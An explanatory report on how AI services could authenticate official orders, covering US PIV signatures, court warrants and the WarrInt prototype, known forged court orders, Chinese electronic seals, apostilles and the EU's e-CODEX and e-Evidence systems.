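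The setup also needs maintenance. GSA scheduled a move to a new Federal Bridge for 2026, in which the root would revoke its certificate for the old bridge. GSA warned that the change could affect any federal system that accepts Common Access Cards. An AI service that had stored the old chain could start rejecting genuine military signatures.

### Could AI systems use PIV to verify orders?

PIV looks like a ready-made basis for checking executive-branch orders because the government has already investigated the cardholders, given signing keys to those with government email accounts, and set up yearly audits of the issuers. An AI company would need only the federal root and suitable software, and the revocation data is public. To sign as Chen, a forger would normally need her card and PIN. The Federal Register's portal also shows that agencies can sign official documents routinely.

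The main objection is that PIV establishes who signed an order, while the order's force depends on the signer's authority to give it. NIST expressly leaves authorisation outside the standard. A park ranger could use a genuine card to sign an order that only the Secretary of the Interior may give, and the signature would be valid. The Office of the Federal Register can manage this risk because it deals with registered users whose agencies decide who may sign. An AI company has no such arrangement, so it would need a current record of who holds each office and what that office may order, which PIV does not provide. If the company rejected every order without a PIV signature, it would also reject many genuine ones.

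PIV is therefore not enough to verify an order, but it would be a useful first check. A valid signature from a federal issuer would exclude most outside forgers and give the AI company a named person at a named agency. The company could then confirm that person's authority with the agency, using contact details that did not come with the order.

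## Why can a machine not check most United States court orders?

PIV cards belong to the executive branch, and the federal courts have no comparable system for signing their orders. A typical court order carries an ink signature, a picture of one, or a typed name. Demands for customers' data, which an AI company may well receive, also tend to be sealed, so the public can't see them and the court may not acknowledge that they exist.

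In *WarrInt*, Ukani, Greer and colleagues traced how these demands reach companies. They interviewed federal agents, prosecutors, magistrate judges, court clerks and compliance staff at several of the largest online services. They then built a forgery-detection prototype that would fit the courts' existing practices.

### A search warrant from application to service

Federal investigators mostly use three kinds of demand for stored data. A subpoena can obtain basic subscriber records, such as a name and billing details. An order under section 2703(d) of title 18 of the US Code can obtain metadata, such as who wrote to whom. Only a search warrant can obtain the content of messages. A judge must approve a warrant or a 2703(d) order, but no judge reviews or signs a grand jury subpoena. An AI that required a judge's signature would therefore reject genuine subpoenas.

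Suppose investigators want a suspect's stored messages from an online service. A federal prosecutor fills in an application and a proposed warrant, and an agent swears to a statement explaining why the messages probably contain evidence of a crime. One attachment gives the provider's address, and another lists the data the provider must hand over. A magistrate judge questions the agent under oath, sometimes changes the warrant, and then signs and dates it.

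A judge may sign a printout in ink, which a clerk then scans, or paste an image of a signature into the PDF. Ukani and colleagues found at least half a dozen improvised ways of putting judges' signatures on PDFs.

The clerk then gives the warrant a case number, which often doesn't exist until the judge has heard the request, and may add a stamp or seal. If the judge had digitally signed the whole file, these additions would change it and the signature would no longer match. The courts could avoid this by having somebody sign after the clerk has finished, but they would have to change the routine in 94 federal districts, each of which runs its own affairs.

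A warrant is legally binding without the case number or stamp. Agents still prefer to serve a warrant that has both, because they expect companies to balk at anything that looks unusual.

The agent usually receives the finished PDF by email and then serves it on the company. Pitney Bowes accepts electronic requests by fax, GitHub accepts post and email, and Electronic Arts requires service in person. A digital signature would be lost if the order were printed, faxed or captured in a screenshot. Ukani and colleagues found that federal agents had filed screenshots of court documents with all their browser tabs showing, and that the courts had accepted them.

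Many large companies use online portals, where an officer has to register before uploading a warrant. OpenAI uses one run by a company called Kodex. A portal helps by checking the sender, but the United States has more than 1.2 million sworn officers and no central register of them. Each portal operator therefore decides in its own way who is genuine, for example by recognising an email address that ends in fbi.gov. Someone who has broken into a police email account may pass that test. The FBI warned in 2024 that criminals were using compromised government accounts to send forged legal requests.

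At the company, paralegals and lawyers check that the warrant has a signature, a date and the right addressee, and that it is the right kind of order for the data. This normally takes less than ten minutes. They can't confirm that a warrant is genuine by calling the courthouse, because clerks may not answer questions about sealed orders.

### What the courts' filing system records

Most other federal orders go through Case Management/Electronic Case Files (CM/ECF), the courts' electronic filing system. Each case has a docket, a numbered list of everything filed in it. The public can read unsealed dockets and documents on a website called PACER, normally for ten cents a page.

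CM/ECF identifies people by login and password, and the documents need only a typed name. Under the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Washington's *ECF Administrative Procedures* (2025), a judge may sign an order with "s/" followed by the judge's name, and the order has the same force as a signed paper one. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Local Rule L.R. 5-4.7.3* gives electronically filed orders full force even if they lack an original signature from a judge or clerk.

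These rules make sense inside the court, where the important thing is that the court itself filed the order. But a PDF that has left the court's filing system carries no proof of where it came from. Some orders have no PDF at all. In the Eastern District of Washington, for example, a judge can grant a routine request by typing a docket entry, which is the court's only order on the matter.

When someone files a document, CM/ECF emails the registered parties a notice of electronic filing with the text of the docket entry and a link to the document. In the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, *Local Rule L.R. 5-4.7.2* treats this notice as certification that the document is a true copy of the original. But an AI company that isn't a party to the case wouldn't normally receive the notice. Someone could forward it to the company, but a forger could write an email that looks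 the same.

Federal courts often keep search warrants out of CM/ECF, their electronic filing system. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Washington exempts warrant applications from electronic filing and requires sealed documents to be on paper. According to Ukani and colleagues, many districts now require paper for sealed documents because they worry about the security of CM/ECF.

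### The electronic document stamp

The notice of electronic filing also contains a code called the electronic document stamp. *Verify a Document*, from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, describes it as a unique identifier that the system assigns to each document at filing. If anyone later replaces or modifies the stored PDF, the system produces a different stamp.

To check a stamp, a user opens the "Verify a Document" page in CM/ECF and enters the case and document numbers. The system then shows the docket entry, the original stamp and the current stamp, and reports whether the stamps match.

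The user never uploads the PDF they received, so a match shows only that the court's stored copy hasn't changed since filing. To authenticate the received copy, the user would also have to download the court's version and compare the two.

The verification page is on CM/ECF's Utilities menu. Registered filers can probably use it, because the Eastern District of Washington directs lawyers to the same menu for another purpose. Under the Central District of California's rule, people confirm the stamp with the Clerk of Court. Unlike checking a digital signature, neither route is open to every recipient. An AI company outside the case would normally have to contact the clerk. The system also can't check a warrant that the court keeps only on paper, because there is no stored PDF to compare.

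### Forged orders

Making a convincing forgery takes little skill. A forger can find genuine warrants to copy on PACER. Ukani and colleagues used Adobe Acrobat to replace the email address in one, and they could reproduce the speckles of the surrounding scanned text.

Many of the known forgeries were attempts to remove unwanted search results. Michael Arnstein, who ran a sapphire company, sued over criticism he considered libellous and won a genuine order, which he sent to Google. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, he then sent Google 11 more orders, apparently forged, that carried the same case caption and a copy of the judge's signature. Arnstein pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy to forge a federal judge's signature. In July 2019 CBS News reported that it had found fraudulent court orders used to change Google's results.

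The practice seems to have continued. In September, Manney (2026) reported in *Your SEO Guy Should Probably Not Be Fabricating Federal Court Orders* that a Securities and Exchange Commission probe had revealed another case, in which a reputation-management firm fabricated federal court orders to manipulate search results.

A forged demand for data can do worse damage than a forged takedown order, because a company can restore a web page it wrongly removed but can't take back information it has disclosed. In September 2023 Verizon gave a woman's address to her stalker in response to a fraudulent search warrant.

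Two prosecutions in 2026 concern forged signatures of federal judges. According to WRGA's *Man accused of using fake Chief Justice Roberts signature* (2026), prosecutors allege that Joshua Culver filed a false order dismissing his own criminal case in an Indiana county court in September 2025. The order allegedly carried a forged signature of Chief Justice John Roberts and a counterfeit Supreme Court seal. A federal grand jury indicted Culver on one count over the signature and seal and four counts of impersonating a federal officer or employee, and officers arrested him in Colorado in August 2026. KESQ's *Riverside couple arrested in alleged federal Judge signature forgery* (2026) reports that officers arrested Alan Cadena and LayCee Sprouse, a couple from Riverside, California, in September 2026. They are accused of forging a federal judge's signature on an order for the return of their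 four children.

The order in the Culver case would have been suspicious even with a perfect signature, since it would be extraordinary for the Chief Justice to dismiss a pending case in a county court. An AI that knew some court procedure could notice that, but this knowledge would not help it detect a warrant copied from a real one with only the email address changed.

### The first signed order and the 2021 bill

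The technology for signing court orders digitally has been available since at least August 2009, when Judge Facciola used it to sign an order. The companies involved announced this as the start of "a new era" in a press release published by Dark Reading (2009). His certificate came from the National Notary Association, a private body, and another company supplied a timestamp. Anyone with the free Adobe Reader program could validate the order automatically, but most recipients of federal orders today cannot do the same.

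Congress has since considered requiring such signatures. The *Digital Authenticity for Court Orders Act of 2021*, which Senators Wyden, Tillis and Whitehouse introduced, covered orders addressed to people outside the case. These included wiretap orders, search warrants, demands for stored communications, domain seizures and orders to remove online content. The bill applied to federal, state and tribal courts.

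The bill would have put pressure on both courts and companies. Once its main rules took effect, a company could have ignored an unsigned order without being liable for contempt. A company that obeyed an unsigned order would have lost several legal protections for handing over the data. Both rules had exceptions for times when a court's signing system was down. The General Services Administration would have offered courts a free signing service, with a public interface for software to check the signatures.

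Even if Congress had enacted the bill in 2021, it would not have taken full effect for years. NIST and the courts' administrators would have had up to two years to produce technical standards. Every federal court would have had to start signing these orders digitally within four years after that, and the ban on issuing unsigned ones would have begun six years after the standards. The ban could therefore have begun as late as 2029, or 2031 if the Judicial Conference, the federal courts' policy-making body, had used its power to delay.

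The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and never became law. Its supporters included Yelp, which had received fraudulent orders to remove reviews. In his office's announcement, *Wyden, Tillis and Whitehouse Introduce Bipartisan Bill To Combat Counterfeit Court Orders* (2021), Senator Ron Wyden said that counterfeit court orders, unlike many problems in tech policy, were not a hard problem.

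Ukani and colleagues disagree, because the courts still use paper and clerks still edit orders after judges sign them. Wyden was right about the cryptography, which worked in 2009, but his bill would have required thousands of judges and clerks to change how they produce documents. Ukani and colleagues point out that federal courts change slowly. From 1946, the rule on search warrants took more than thirty years to allow agents to swear their statements by telephone, and another 34 to allow electronic service.

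According to the bill's findings, Congress requires one executive-branch agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, to digitally sign its subpoenas, and recipients should not treat an unsigned one as valid. An AI could therefore reject any unsigned subpoena from that agency, but the same rule would be wrong for nearly all court orders.

### WarrInt

The prototype that Ukani and colleagues built, WarrInt, is designed to work with paper and with clerks who make changes. It signs the words of an order instead of the file, and it prints the signature on the order itself. The process has four steps:

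1. After the judge has signed, software in the clerk's office reads the document with optical character recognition (OCR), which turns a picture of text into text. It records every word and where the word stands on the page.
2. The software signs this record with the private key of the judge or the court.
3. It compresses the record and the signature into a dense barcode and adds it to the order as one extra page. The order can then go through a printer, a scanner or a fax machine.
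4. The company's software reads the barcode and checks the signature. It runs OCR on the order as received, compares the two sets of words line by line, and draws a box around anything that differs.

A legal analyst then decides whether each difference matters. A court stamp added after the barcode was made is probably harmless, but a different email address in the list of accounts is not. A conventional digital signature would fail verification in either case without showing where the document had changed.

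Ukani and colleagues collected 257 documents from PACER, mostly search warrants. They used 127 while developing the software and kept the other 130 for testing. They simulated forgeries by either replacing an account name or other identifier with random characters, or changing a single character to one that OCR often confuses with it, such as "l" for "i". They tested the altered documents both as PDFs and as printed and scanned copies.

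WarrInt missed 3 of 640 altered identifiers (about 0.5%), all of them single-character changes. Two were the same change from "agent" to "agcnt", missed in both the PDF and the scan, and the third was an "i" changed to an "l" in a scan. Each missed identifier appeared at least twice in its document, and WarrInt flagged another instance of it, so Ukani and colleagues count no document as a successful forgery. Their count depends on an analyst looking carefully at every box.

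False alarms make it harder to check an order carefully. They were rare when the order stayed digital, at about one in every fifty pages. Scans at the lowest resolution averaged about 2.2 a page, although half of the pages had one or none. At the average rate, a 16-page warrant would have about 35 false alarms to check, and an analyst now spends only a few minutes on the whole document. Many false alarms are on specks of dust or standard wording, but some are harder to dismiss. In a sample of 100 scanned documents with at least one false alarm, 20 had one on an identifier. In eight of those, the OCR had read the "@" in an email address as an "a".

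Ukani and colleagues have not yet tested WarrInt with real analysts, or with pages that someone has folded or spilled coffee on. They acknowledge several other limits:

- **Districts without the system.** A demand for stored data can come from any federal district, so a forger could imitate one that hasn't adopted WarrInt.
- **Missing barcodes.** A forger can leave the barcode page out, and an honest agent can lose it. A missing page becomes suspicious only once a court has committed itself to using barcodes on every order after a certain date.
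- **Keys and certificates.** Somebody would have to issue certificates to the courts, protect the private keys and revoke those that go missing. A separate key for each judge would tell a company more than one key for a whole district, but it would also mean more keys to lose.
- **State courts.** The tests covered only federal documents, and a large share of the demands that companies receive come from the states.

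The prototype also lacks certificates. Its barcode contains the signer's public key but nothing to show whose key it is, so an impostor could sign a fake order with a new key pair. The designers intend a real version to include a certificate. The federal courts would need a public-key infrastructure to issue certificates, and building one is probably more work than adding a barcode page.

### Looking up the docket or checking a signature

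A company can check an order in a public case without waiting for the courts to adopt signatures. It can look the order up on PACER, and software can do much of the lookup. Each district court's website has a certificate that lets an ordinary browser confirm that it has reached the right site. The company should find the site independently, since a link in the email that brought the order might lead to an imitation.

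A forged default judgment from 2019, described by The Volokh Conspiracy, shows why the docket is useful. Its file stamp was dated two days before the judge had supposedly signed it. The stamp seemed to come from another document in the case, and the signature from a later order. A careful forger could have avoided these mistakes. But the court's docket showed no default judgment, and the forger could not have changed that without getting into the court's records.

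The company has to find the particular order on the docket and compare its text with the copy it received. Checking only that the case exists would not have exposed Arnstein's forgeries, which named a real case, a real judge and a real dispute.

The docket can also show that an order is out of date. If a judge issues an injunction in March and withdraws it in June, a digital signature on the March order will still be valid in July, but the docket will show the withdrawal. For public orders, I would therefore rank a docket lookup above a signature check even if both were available, although checking a signature would be quicker and would work when the court's website was down.

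A takedown order that is missing from a public docket is probably false, but a genuine sealed warrant will normally be missing too, so looking it up doesn't help a company authenticate it. A digital signature would help most with sealed warrants, because the company could check it without asking the court anything. Until courts provide one, the company can contact the agent or prosecutor named in the warrant, using details it finds independently, as some providers already do. The prosecutor could reply with a message signed with a PIV card, but that would confirm only the prosecutor's part in the warrant, not the judge's.

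Some fraudulent orders would pass both a docket check and a signature check. Fortune (2016) described a scheme, discovered by Eugene Volokh and Paul Levy, in which reputation companies filed libel suits against fake defendants and then told Google that a court had ordered the content removed. An order obtained that way is on the docket, and a judge could have signed it digitally in good faith.

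## How do electronic official seals work in China?

In China, an official document's authority has traditionally come more from the seal of the government body, or "organ," that issued it than from any official's signature, whereas a US warrant gets its authority from the judge who signs it. An electronic seal puts a picture of the organ's seal on a file and adds digital signatures that software can check.

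China's cabinet, the State Council (1999), issued the rules for the physical seals. Every seal is round, with the national emblem or a five-pointed star in the middle. The State Council's seal is 6 centimetres across, and a ministry's or province's is 5. Ministries and provinces receive their seals from the State Council, so a genuine seal also shows that a higher body has recognised the organ that holds it.

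Companies rely on seals too. The law firm Rödl & Partner writes in *China Introduces Nationwide Rules for Electronic Seals* (2025), "Whoever controls the seal, controls the company." Government organs face a similar risk, because anyone who steals their seals can produce documents that look official.

### The legal force of an electronic seal

China's main statute on the subject is the National People's Congress Standing Committee's *Electronic Signature Law* (2004), in force since April 2005. It treats an electronic signature as reliable if the signing key belongs only to the signer, the signer alone controls it when signing, and any later change to the signature or the document can be detected. Under Article 14, a reliable signature has the same force as a handwritten signature or a seal. EU law gives the force of a handwritten signature only to qualified electronic signatures, not to electronic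 seals.

Article 9 treats a message as the sender's if the recipient checks it by a method the sender accepts and the result matches, unless the two sides have agreed otherwise. A company that followed an organ's official checking procedure could rely on this rule if the organ later denied sending the order.

In April 2019, the State Council (2019) issued Order 716, its provisions on online government services. The order gives electronic seals the same force as physical ones and requires ministries and local governments to use seals from a single national system.

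In practice there were many seal systems. Hangzhou Municipal Government (2020) reported that organisations often had several electronic seals, which different bodies had authorised under different standards, and that nobody could trace their use. Shenzhen Municipal Government's explanation of its certificate standard describes a platform that must handle both standard and non-standard seals. When the regulator, the State Cryptography Administration, explained the draft *Measures for Administration of Electronic Seals* (2025) in May 2025, it still listed recognition of seals between regions and departments among the difficult problems.

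The General Office of the State Council's *Measures for Administration of Electronic Seals* (2025) took effect on 27 September 2025. They confirm that electronic and physical seals have equal force, and they require sealed files to be recognised across regions and departments. They cover administrative organs, companies, public institutions and social organisations.

Courts are not on that list. Article 36 provides only that state organs outside the administration "may" follow the Measures. A Chinese court order could carry a seal that the court system manages under its own rules, so an AI should not assume that the checks for a ministry's seal will work on it.

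### What the seal contains

The Standardization Administration's technical standard for these seals, *GB/T 38540-2020* (2020), defines a seal as a signed data structure, of which the picture is only one part. Its older standard for Party and government organs, *GB/T 33481-2016* (2016), lists the information that software should be able to read from a seal.

Suppose that the transport bureau of Anlin, an imaginary city, has an electronic seal. It might look like this.

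| Part of the seal | Content in the example |
|---|---|
| Identifier | A code for this particular seal |
| Type and name | Official seal, Anlin Transport Bureau |
| Image | The same round design as the bureau's physical seal |
| Permitted certificates | One certificate, belonging to the bureau |
| Validity | 1 January 2026 to 31 December 2028 |
| Maker | The certificate of the office that made the seal |
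| Maker's signature | A digital signature over the seal's contents |

To seal an order, the bureau's software first checks that the seal is valid and that the bureau's certificate is on the permitted list. It then computes a hash of the order and signs it with the bureau's private key. The finished file therefore carries the maker's digital signature, which protects the seal, and the bureau's, which protects the order.

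Both signatures are necessary because every sealed file contains a copy of the seal. A forger who has received a genuine order can copy the whole seal into a false order, and the maker's signature on it will still be valid because the seal hasn't changed. But the forger doesn't have the bureau's private key, so they can't sign the false order as the bureau.

The forger could sign with a different key, but that key's certificate would not be on the seal's list of permitted certificates. Adding it to the list would change the seal and invalidate the maker's signature. The forger could also make a new seal and sign it as the maker, but the certificate used for that signature would not lead to a trust anchor.

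The permitted list contains either whole certificates or their hashes, so if the bureau renews its certificate, the new one won't match. The software will then prompt the bureau to have the seal remade.

### The checks in order

Suppose an AI service for taxi companies receives a sealed order from the Anlin bureau to stop assigning rides near the airport. *GB/T 38540-2020* sets out these checks on the seal and the certificates:

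1. The verifier reads the sealing data and extracts the seal and the certificate that the signer used.
2. It compares that certificate with the permitted list inside the seal.
3. It checks the seal itself, starting with the data format and the maker's signature. It then checks the maker's certificate, including the chain to a trust anchor, the dates, revocation and the permitted use of the key. Last, it checks the seal's own dates.
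4. It checks that the seal was in a normal state at the moment of sealing.
5. It checks the signer's certificate in the same way as the maker's.

The verifier must also check the bureau's signature against the order to detect changes to the text. For most of these steps, a failure ends the procedure with an error code.

An order can still pass verification after its seal expires or is cancelled, if the seal was valid when the order was sealed. For example, if a bureau seals an order in March and its seal is cancelled in a June merger, a verifier can still accept the order in September. If the sealing time were July, the check would fail. The sealing time may come from a third party's timestamp, but *GB/T 33481-2016* also lets software record it as plain text. In that case, someone who kept the key after the merger could backdate an order to March.

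The standard is more lenient about the maker's certificate. If that certificate was already invalid at the time of sealing, the verifier only has to record a reminder. A system that reads only the final result could miss this, so it should also read the reminders.

According to *GB/T 33481-2016*, an offline check can establish that a seal is authentic but not that the seal and its certificate are still valid. To confirm validity, the verifier has to query the system that publishes each seal's status. The result must show whether the check was online or offline, and an AI should treat a successful offline check as provisional.

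### Why foreign software often cannot check a seal

Chinese electronic seals commonly use two national algorithms, SM2 for signatures and SM3 for hashing. SM2 is based on elliptic curves, unlike RSA. *GB/T 38540-2020* requires a seal that uses SM2 to use SM3 as well. NIST does not include SM2 among the signature methods it approves for US federal agencies, so software written for Western requirements may not support it. A program that supports only SHA-256 would compute a different hash from the same order and could not verify the signature.

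The verifier also needs a Chinese trust anchor, which is harder to add than the algorithms. Under the State Cryptography Administration's *Measures for Administration of Electronic Certification Services for E-Government* (2024), only bodies it has approved may certify government signatures. These bodies must have at least 30 specialist staff, and their systems must be located in China and meet Chinese cryptographic standards. Foreign programs are unlikely to include these bodies' root certificates by default. The 2025 Measures promote sharing certificate chains, but they don't require a public machine-readable list like the European Commission's.

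The seal's structure is a further obstacle. A program that supports only ordinary PDF signatures would not compare the signer's certificate with the permitted list, so it could accept a file that a Chinese validator would reject.

Some Chinese seals are easier to check from abroad. A presentation on the website of the Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH) describes China's e-Apostille, an electronic certificate that helps people use a Chinese public document in another country. Recipients can check its seal in a PDF reader. They can also scan a QR code, follow a link, enter the details on an official website or upload the file there. An AI should find the website independently of the document, as it should with a US court's docket.

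Software that lacks the algorithm or the trust anchor to verify a seal should report the result as "indeterminate", and the AI service should then look for a Chinese validator or ask the issuing organ.

### Who approves, makes, keeps and cancels a seal

Under the 2025 Measures, each province and each State Council department chooses an issuing department, which handles applications and cancellations, and a making unit, which produces the seals and keeps records of them. To get its seal, the Anlin bureau would have to submit proof that its application had succeeded and the document that established the bureau. The making unit checks both. A licensed certification authority supplies the certificate, and the seal may not remain valid after the certificate expires.

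*GB/T 33481-2016* requires a designated person in the bureau to keep the device, usually a USB key, that holds the cryptographic key. Some organs store their seals in a central system instead. An employee who wants to seal a document asks for permission, a reviewer examines the request, and an operator applies the seal. The bureau must log the document, the seal, the operator and the time.

These rules reduce the risk that one person will misuse the seal, but an outsider can't tell whether the bureau followed them, because an operator who skipped the review could still produce a file that passes every check.

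If somebody steals the key, the *Electronic Signature Law* requires the signer to promptly warn those concerned and stop using the key. A signer who does not must pay for the resulting losses. The bureau must also report a suspension of the seal to the making unit, which must run a service for looking up a seal's status.

An organ must cancel its seal if it changes its name, merges, splits or closes. If it doesn't apply for cancellation, the issuing department can start the process itself. The making unit can also mark a seal invalid if a contractor made it improperly or the certification authority broke the law. A genuine organ's seal could therefore become invalid through someone else's fault.

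A citizen who receives a sealed document should keep the original file and check it online. A printout shows the seal's image but loses both digital signatures. The Xinyang Municipal Government's *Interim Measures for Electronic Seals in Government Services* therefore treat a printed or converted electronic seal as a photocopy. An AI that receives a screenshot of a sealed order should ask for the original file.

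The 2025 Measures make people liable for forging, altering, stealing or falsely using an electronic seal, but leave the penalties to other laws. Documented cases of forged electronic government seals are hard to find, so there is little public evidence of how well these controls work.

### A seal and a personal signature compared

Seals and personal signatures give a verifier different information about responsibility.

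| Question | Organ's seal | Official's signature |
|---|---|---|
| Which organ issued the order? | The seal names it | The certificate may not name it |
| Which official approved it? | The recipient usually can't tell | The certificate names a person, who may not have used the key |
| What happens when the official leaves? | The seal stays valid | The issuer may need to revoke the certificate |

The 2025 Measures make whoever applies a seal responsible for it. The record of who applied it is in the organ's log, so an investigator could identify the operator, but an AI company normally could not. Even an identified operator may be a clerk who had no part in the decision.

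Some documents carry both kinds of evidence. Xinyang's rules provide for electronic seals for organisations and for their office-holders, such as the head or finance chief. An office-holder's seal can show a recipient which post the signer held, information that German and US certificates often omit.

A seal can also partly indicate what it may be used for. Xinyang's rules distinguish an organ's main seal from special-purpose seals for contracts, invoices and other business. If the airport order carried the Anlin bureau's invoice seal, an AI would have good reason to question it, even if every cryptographic check succeeded. *GB/T 33481-2016* also lets the status service publish a seal's scope of use, but this is optional. Even if the order fell within that scope, the bureau might lack the legal power to restrict taxi services near an airport.

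New identity rules could make it easier to confirm that a state organ exists. In November 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China and ten other bodies set up a voluntary scheme, based on a national blockchain network, through the *Provisions on the Interoperability and Mutual Recognition of Distributed Digital Identities* (2026). A state organ that wants a digital identity applies to the central authority for government staffing and structure, which verifies its details. Organs can also issue verifiable credentials, which resemble the attestations in the EU's wallet. An organ could use one to confirm that an official holds a certain post.

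## How is an official document authenticated in another country?

An AI service in Japan that receives a judgment from Judge Keller in Germany will probably have no trust anchor for her signature. It could install the European Commission's certificate and use the EU's trusted lists, but that wouldn't help with an order from Brazil or Kenya. Even a successful check might give the service only the signer's name.

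Countries mainly authenticate each other's official documents in two ways. An authority in the document's home country can certify the official's signature, or the two countries can exchange documents over a channel that identifies the sender.

### What an apostille certifies

Traditionally, diplomats or consuls of the country where a document would be used certified it, a process called legalisation. HCCH's *Convention Abolishing the Requirement of Legalisation for Foreign Public Documents* (1961), known as the Apostille Convention, abolished this requirement between its members. An authority in the document's home country now adds a certificate called an apostille, and the other country may not demand further proof of the signature. Loussouarn's *Explanatory Report on the Hague Convention of 5 October 1961* calls this "a single check".

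The Convention covers documents from courts, prosecutors and court clerks, most administrative documents, and notarial acts. According to HCCH (2022), an apostille has ten numbered items, four about the document and six about the authority that issued the apostille. The items for Judge Keller's judgment might look like this.

| Item | Content in the example |
|---|---|
| 1. Country | Germany |
| 2. Signed by | Anna Keller |
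| 3. Acting in the capacity of | Judge |
| 4. Bears the seal of | Her court |
| 5–8. Place, date, issuing authority and number | The details of this apostille |
| 9–10. Seal and signature | Those of the issuing authority |

Item 3 of an apostille must give the capacity in which the signer acted, and the issuing authority must record that capacity. This supplies the job title that German and US signing certificates often omit.

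The apostille certifies the signer's capacity as a judge, but not her competence, which is the legal power to issue a particular order. It therefore doesn't show whether her court can order a Japanese company to do anything. It also doesn't certify the content of the judgment, so a judgment based on perjured evidence would get the same apostille as a sound one.

Items 2 and 3 also show whose signature the apostille certifies, which may not be that of the person who signed the order. The Convention allows apostilles for official certificates that accompany private documents, so a fraudster could write a "court order", sign it in front of a notary, and get a genuine apostille for the notary's certificate. The document would look official, but item 3 would read "notary", and an AI that read it would know that no court had been involved.

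If a member of the Convention objects to a new member within six months of being notified, the Convention doesn't apply between those two countries. A verifier therefore has to check that it applies between the country that issued the document and the country where someone wants to use it.

### Electronic apostilles and online registers

A forger can copy a paper apostille as easily as a letterhead. The Convention therefore requires each issuing authority to keep a register of its apostilles and to check an entry for any interested person who asks. In 2006 HCCH launched the electronic Apostille Programme (e-APP), which, according to HCCH's *Background Note on the e-APP*, promotes electronic apostilles and registers that recipients can search online.

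The Convention has more than 120 members. In a report written after October 2024, HCCH counted 56 that had adopted at least one part of the programme and 36 that had adopted both. HCCH's *e-APP Notifications* lists eleven updates from members in 2025 and nine so far in 2026, so the number of adopters has probably grown, although some updates came from countries already in the programme, such as the Philippines. Adoption can also be partial within a country, as in the United States, where it proceeds state by state. Kentucky, Minnesota and Washington were among the states that had adopted both parts.

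A machine could check an electronic apostille in four steps:

1. It reads the country and issuing authority, and confirms through HCCH that the country has designated that authority.
2. It checks the authority's digital signature, and whether the signature covers the underlying document as well as the apostille.
3. It finds the authority's register through HCCH, not through a link in the file, and looks up the apostille's number and date.
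4. It compares the signer's name and capacity with the register, if the register shows them.

The second step still requires a trust anchor, but only for the authorities that issue apostilles, and there are far fewer of them than officials whose signatures they certify. If the software has no such anchor, the register can provide independent evidence, much as a public docket can for a US court order.

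A match in the register doesn't prove that the apostille was issued for the document it's attached to, though. The Convention requires a register to contain only the apostille's number and date, and the signer's name and capacity (or, for an unsigned document, the authority whose seal it bears). If a forger moves the apostille from Judge Keller's real judgment to a false one in her name, these details will still match. A digital signature over both the apostille and the judgment would expose the switch. With a paper apostille, the verifier would need a register that also shows the document, or would have to ask the court.

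Apostille registers also differ between countries. HCCH's *Implementation Chart of the e-APP* shows that Argentina has two, one for apostilles issued up to 14 April 2019 and another for later ones. Software that searched only the newer register would find no record of a genuine apostille from 2018.

Somebody has to request an apostille for each document, which is practical for a final judgment but too slow for an urgent order or for authorities that exchange documents every day.

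### How e-CODEX carries a court document

In the European Union, courts and other authorities can exchange documents through a network called e-CODEX. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2022/850* (2022) sets the legal framework for e-CODEX but doesn't make it compulsory, though other EU laws can build on it. For example, according to EUR-Lex, the system that Member States use to serve court documents across borders is based on e-CODEX.

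Each country has one or more access points. An access point consists of a gateway, which exchanges messages with other gateways, and a connector, which links the gateway to the country's own court systems. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2022/2519* (2022) describes how they work. Suppose Judge Keller's court sends a signed document to a court in Madrid:

1. The German court's system passes the document to a German connector, which validates her signature using tools from DSS, the Commission's validator.
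2. The connector writes the result into a report called the TrustOK token. It also packs the documents into a container and signs the container.
3. The German gateway sends the message to the Spanish gateway, with encryption and signatures protecting it on the way.
4. The Spanish connector checks the German connector's signature on the container. The sender gets signed evidence of whether the message went through.

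The token comes as an XML file for software and a PDF for people. The PDF shows whether the legal validation succeeded, marks the technical result as green, yellow or red, and includes the full report from the sending country's software. The Madrid court can therefore read Germany's findings without interpreting a German certificate.

The document may not have a digital signature, since court users in some countries instead log in to a secure system that identifies them and protects what they send. The token then names the sending institution and, if available, the author. This lets countries with different signing practices exchange documents without first agreeing on one method.

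The EU agency eu-LISA is responsible for the connector software, while the Commission maintains the gateway software. eu-LISA also maintains a configuration file that lists every authorised access point. Each access point installs a configuration package that contains the access points' certificates, so the Madrid access point gets its trust anchors from that package. Member States decide who may run an access point and supervise those they authorise. An operator can be a public body, a private company or a lawyers' organisation.

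### Trusting the channel instead of the document

The recipient of a signed PDF checks the document itself, however it arrived. With e-CODEX, the sending country does the difficult checking because it knows its own courts and signatures, and the recipient trusts the document largely because a recognised access point sent it.

The disadvantage is that the recipient depends on someone else's security. An attacker who controlled a German access point could send a false judgment with a green token, and the Madrid connector would accept it. The Madrid court can protect itself by also validating the document's own digital signature, if it has one, but the court has nothing else to check if the German system only logged the user in.

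Removing a compromised access point may also take a week, because under the Commission's specifications a new configuration package takes effect seven days after its creation. Until then, other access points could continue to trust the compromised one, unless the operators have a faster emergency procedure.

A forwarded copy loses the evidence that the channel provided, as happens with filings sent through a German secure mailbox. An AI company that receives the judgment as a PDF from a clerk in Madrid should ask for the token and the signed container, or for delivery through the original channel.

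### How a foreign order for data reaches a provider

Since 18 August 2026, authorities in most EU countries, though not Denmark, have been able to send certain orders directly to a service provider in another EU country. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1543* (2023), known as the e-Evidence Regulation, allows this. A European Production Order requires a provider to hand over stored data for a criminal case. According to McCann FitzGerald's *E-Evidence Regulation*, the provider normally has 10 days to respond, or 8 hours in an emergency. A European Preservation Order only requires the provider to keep the data for 60 days, which the authority can extend by 30 days.

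The articles in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2018)225* cover services that let users communicate with each other and services where storing users' data is a defining component. An AI service that keeps conversations or files for its customers could fall under the second description, but one that stores nothing probably would not. According to Bird & Bird's *EU e-Evidence Package*, the rules exclude online software for which data storage is not an essential feature.

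Every provider covered must name an office or legal representative in the EU to receive orders. Many of these are likely to be in Ireland, so the country is expected to play a central part (The Irish Times, *New EU rules on sharing of digital evidence put Ireland at centre*, 2026).

Suppose a prosecutor in Lisbon wants to know who owns an account with an AI service that has named its Dublin office to receive legal orders. The prosecutor fills in a certificate with the details of the order. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1550* (2025), the certificate goes from the Portuguese system through e-CODEX access points to the Irish system, where the provider collects it on a secure website or through a software interface (API). In most cases, no Irish authority reviews the order first.

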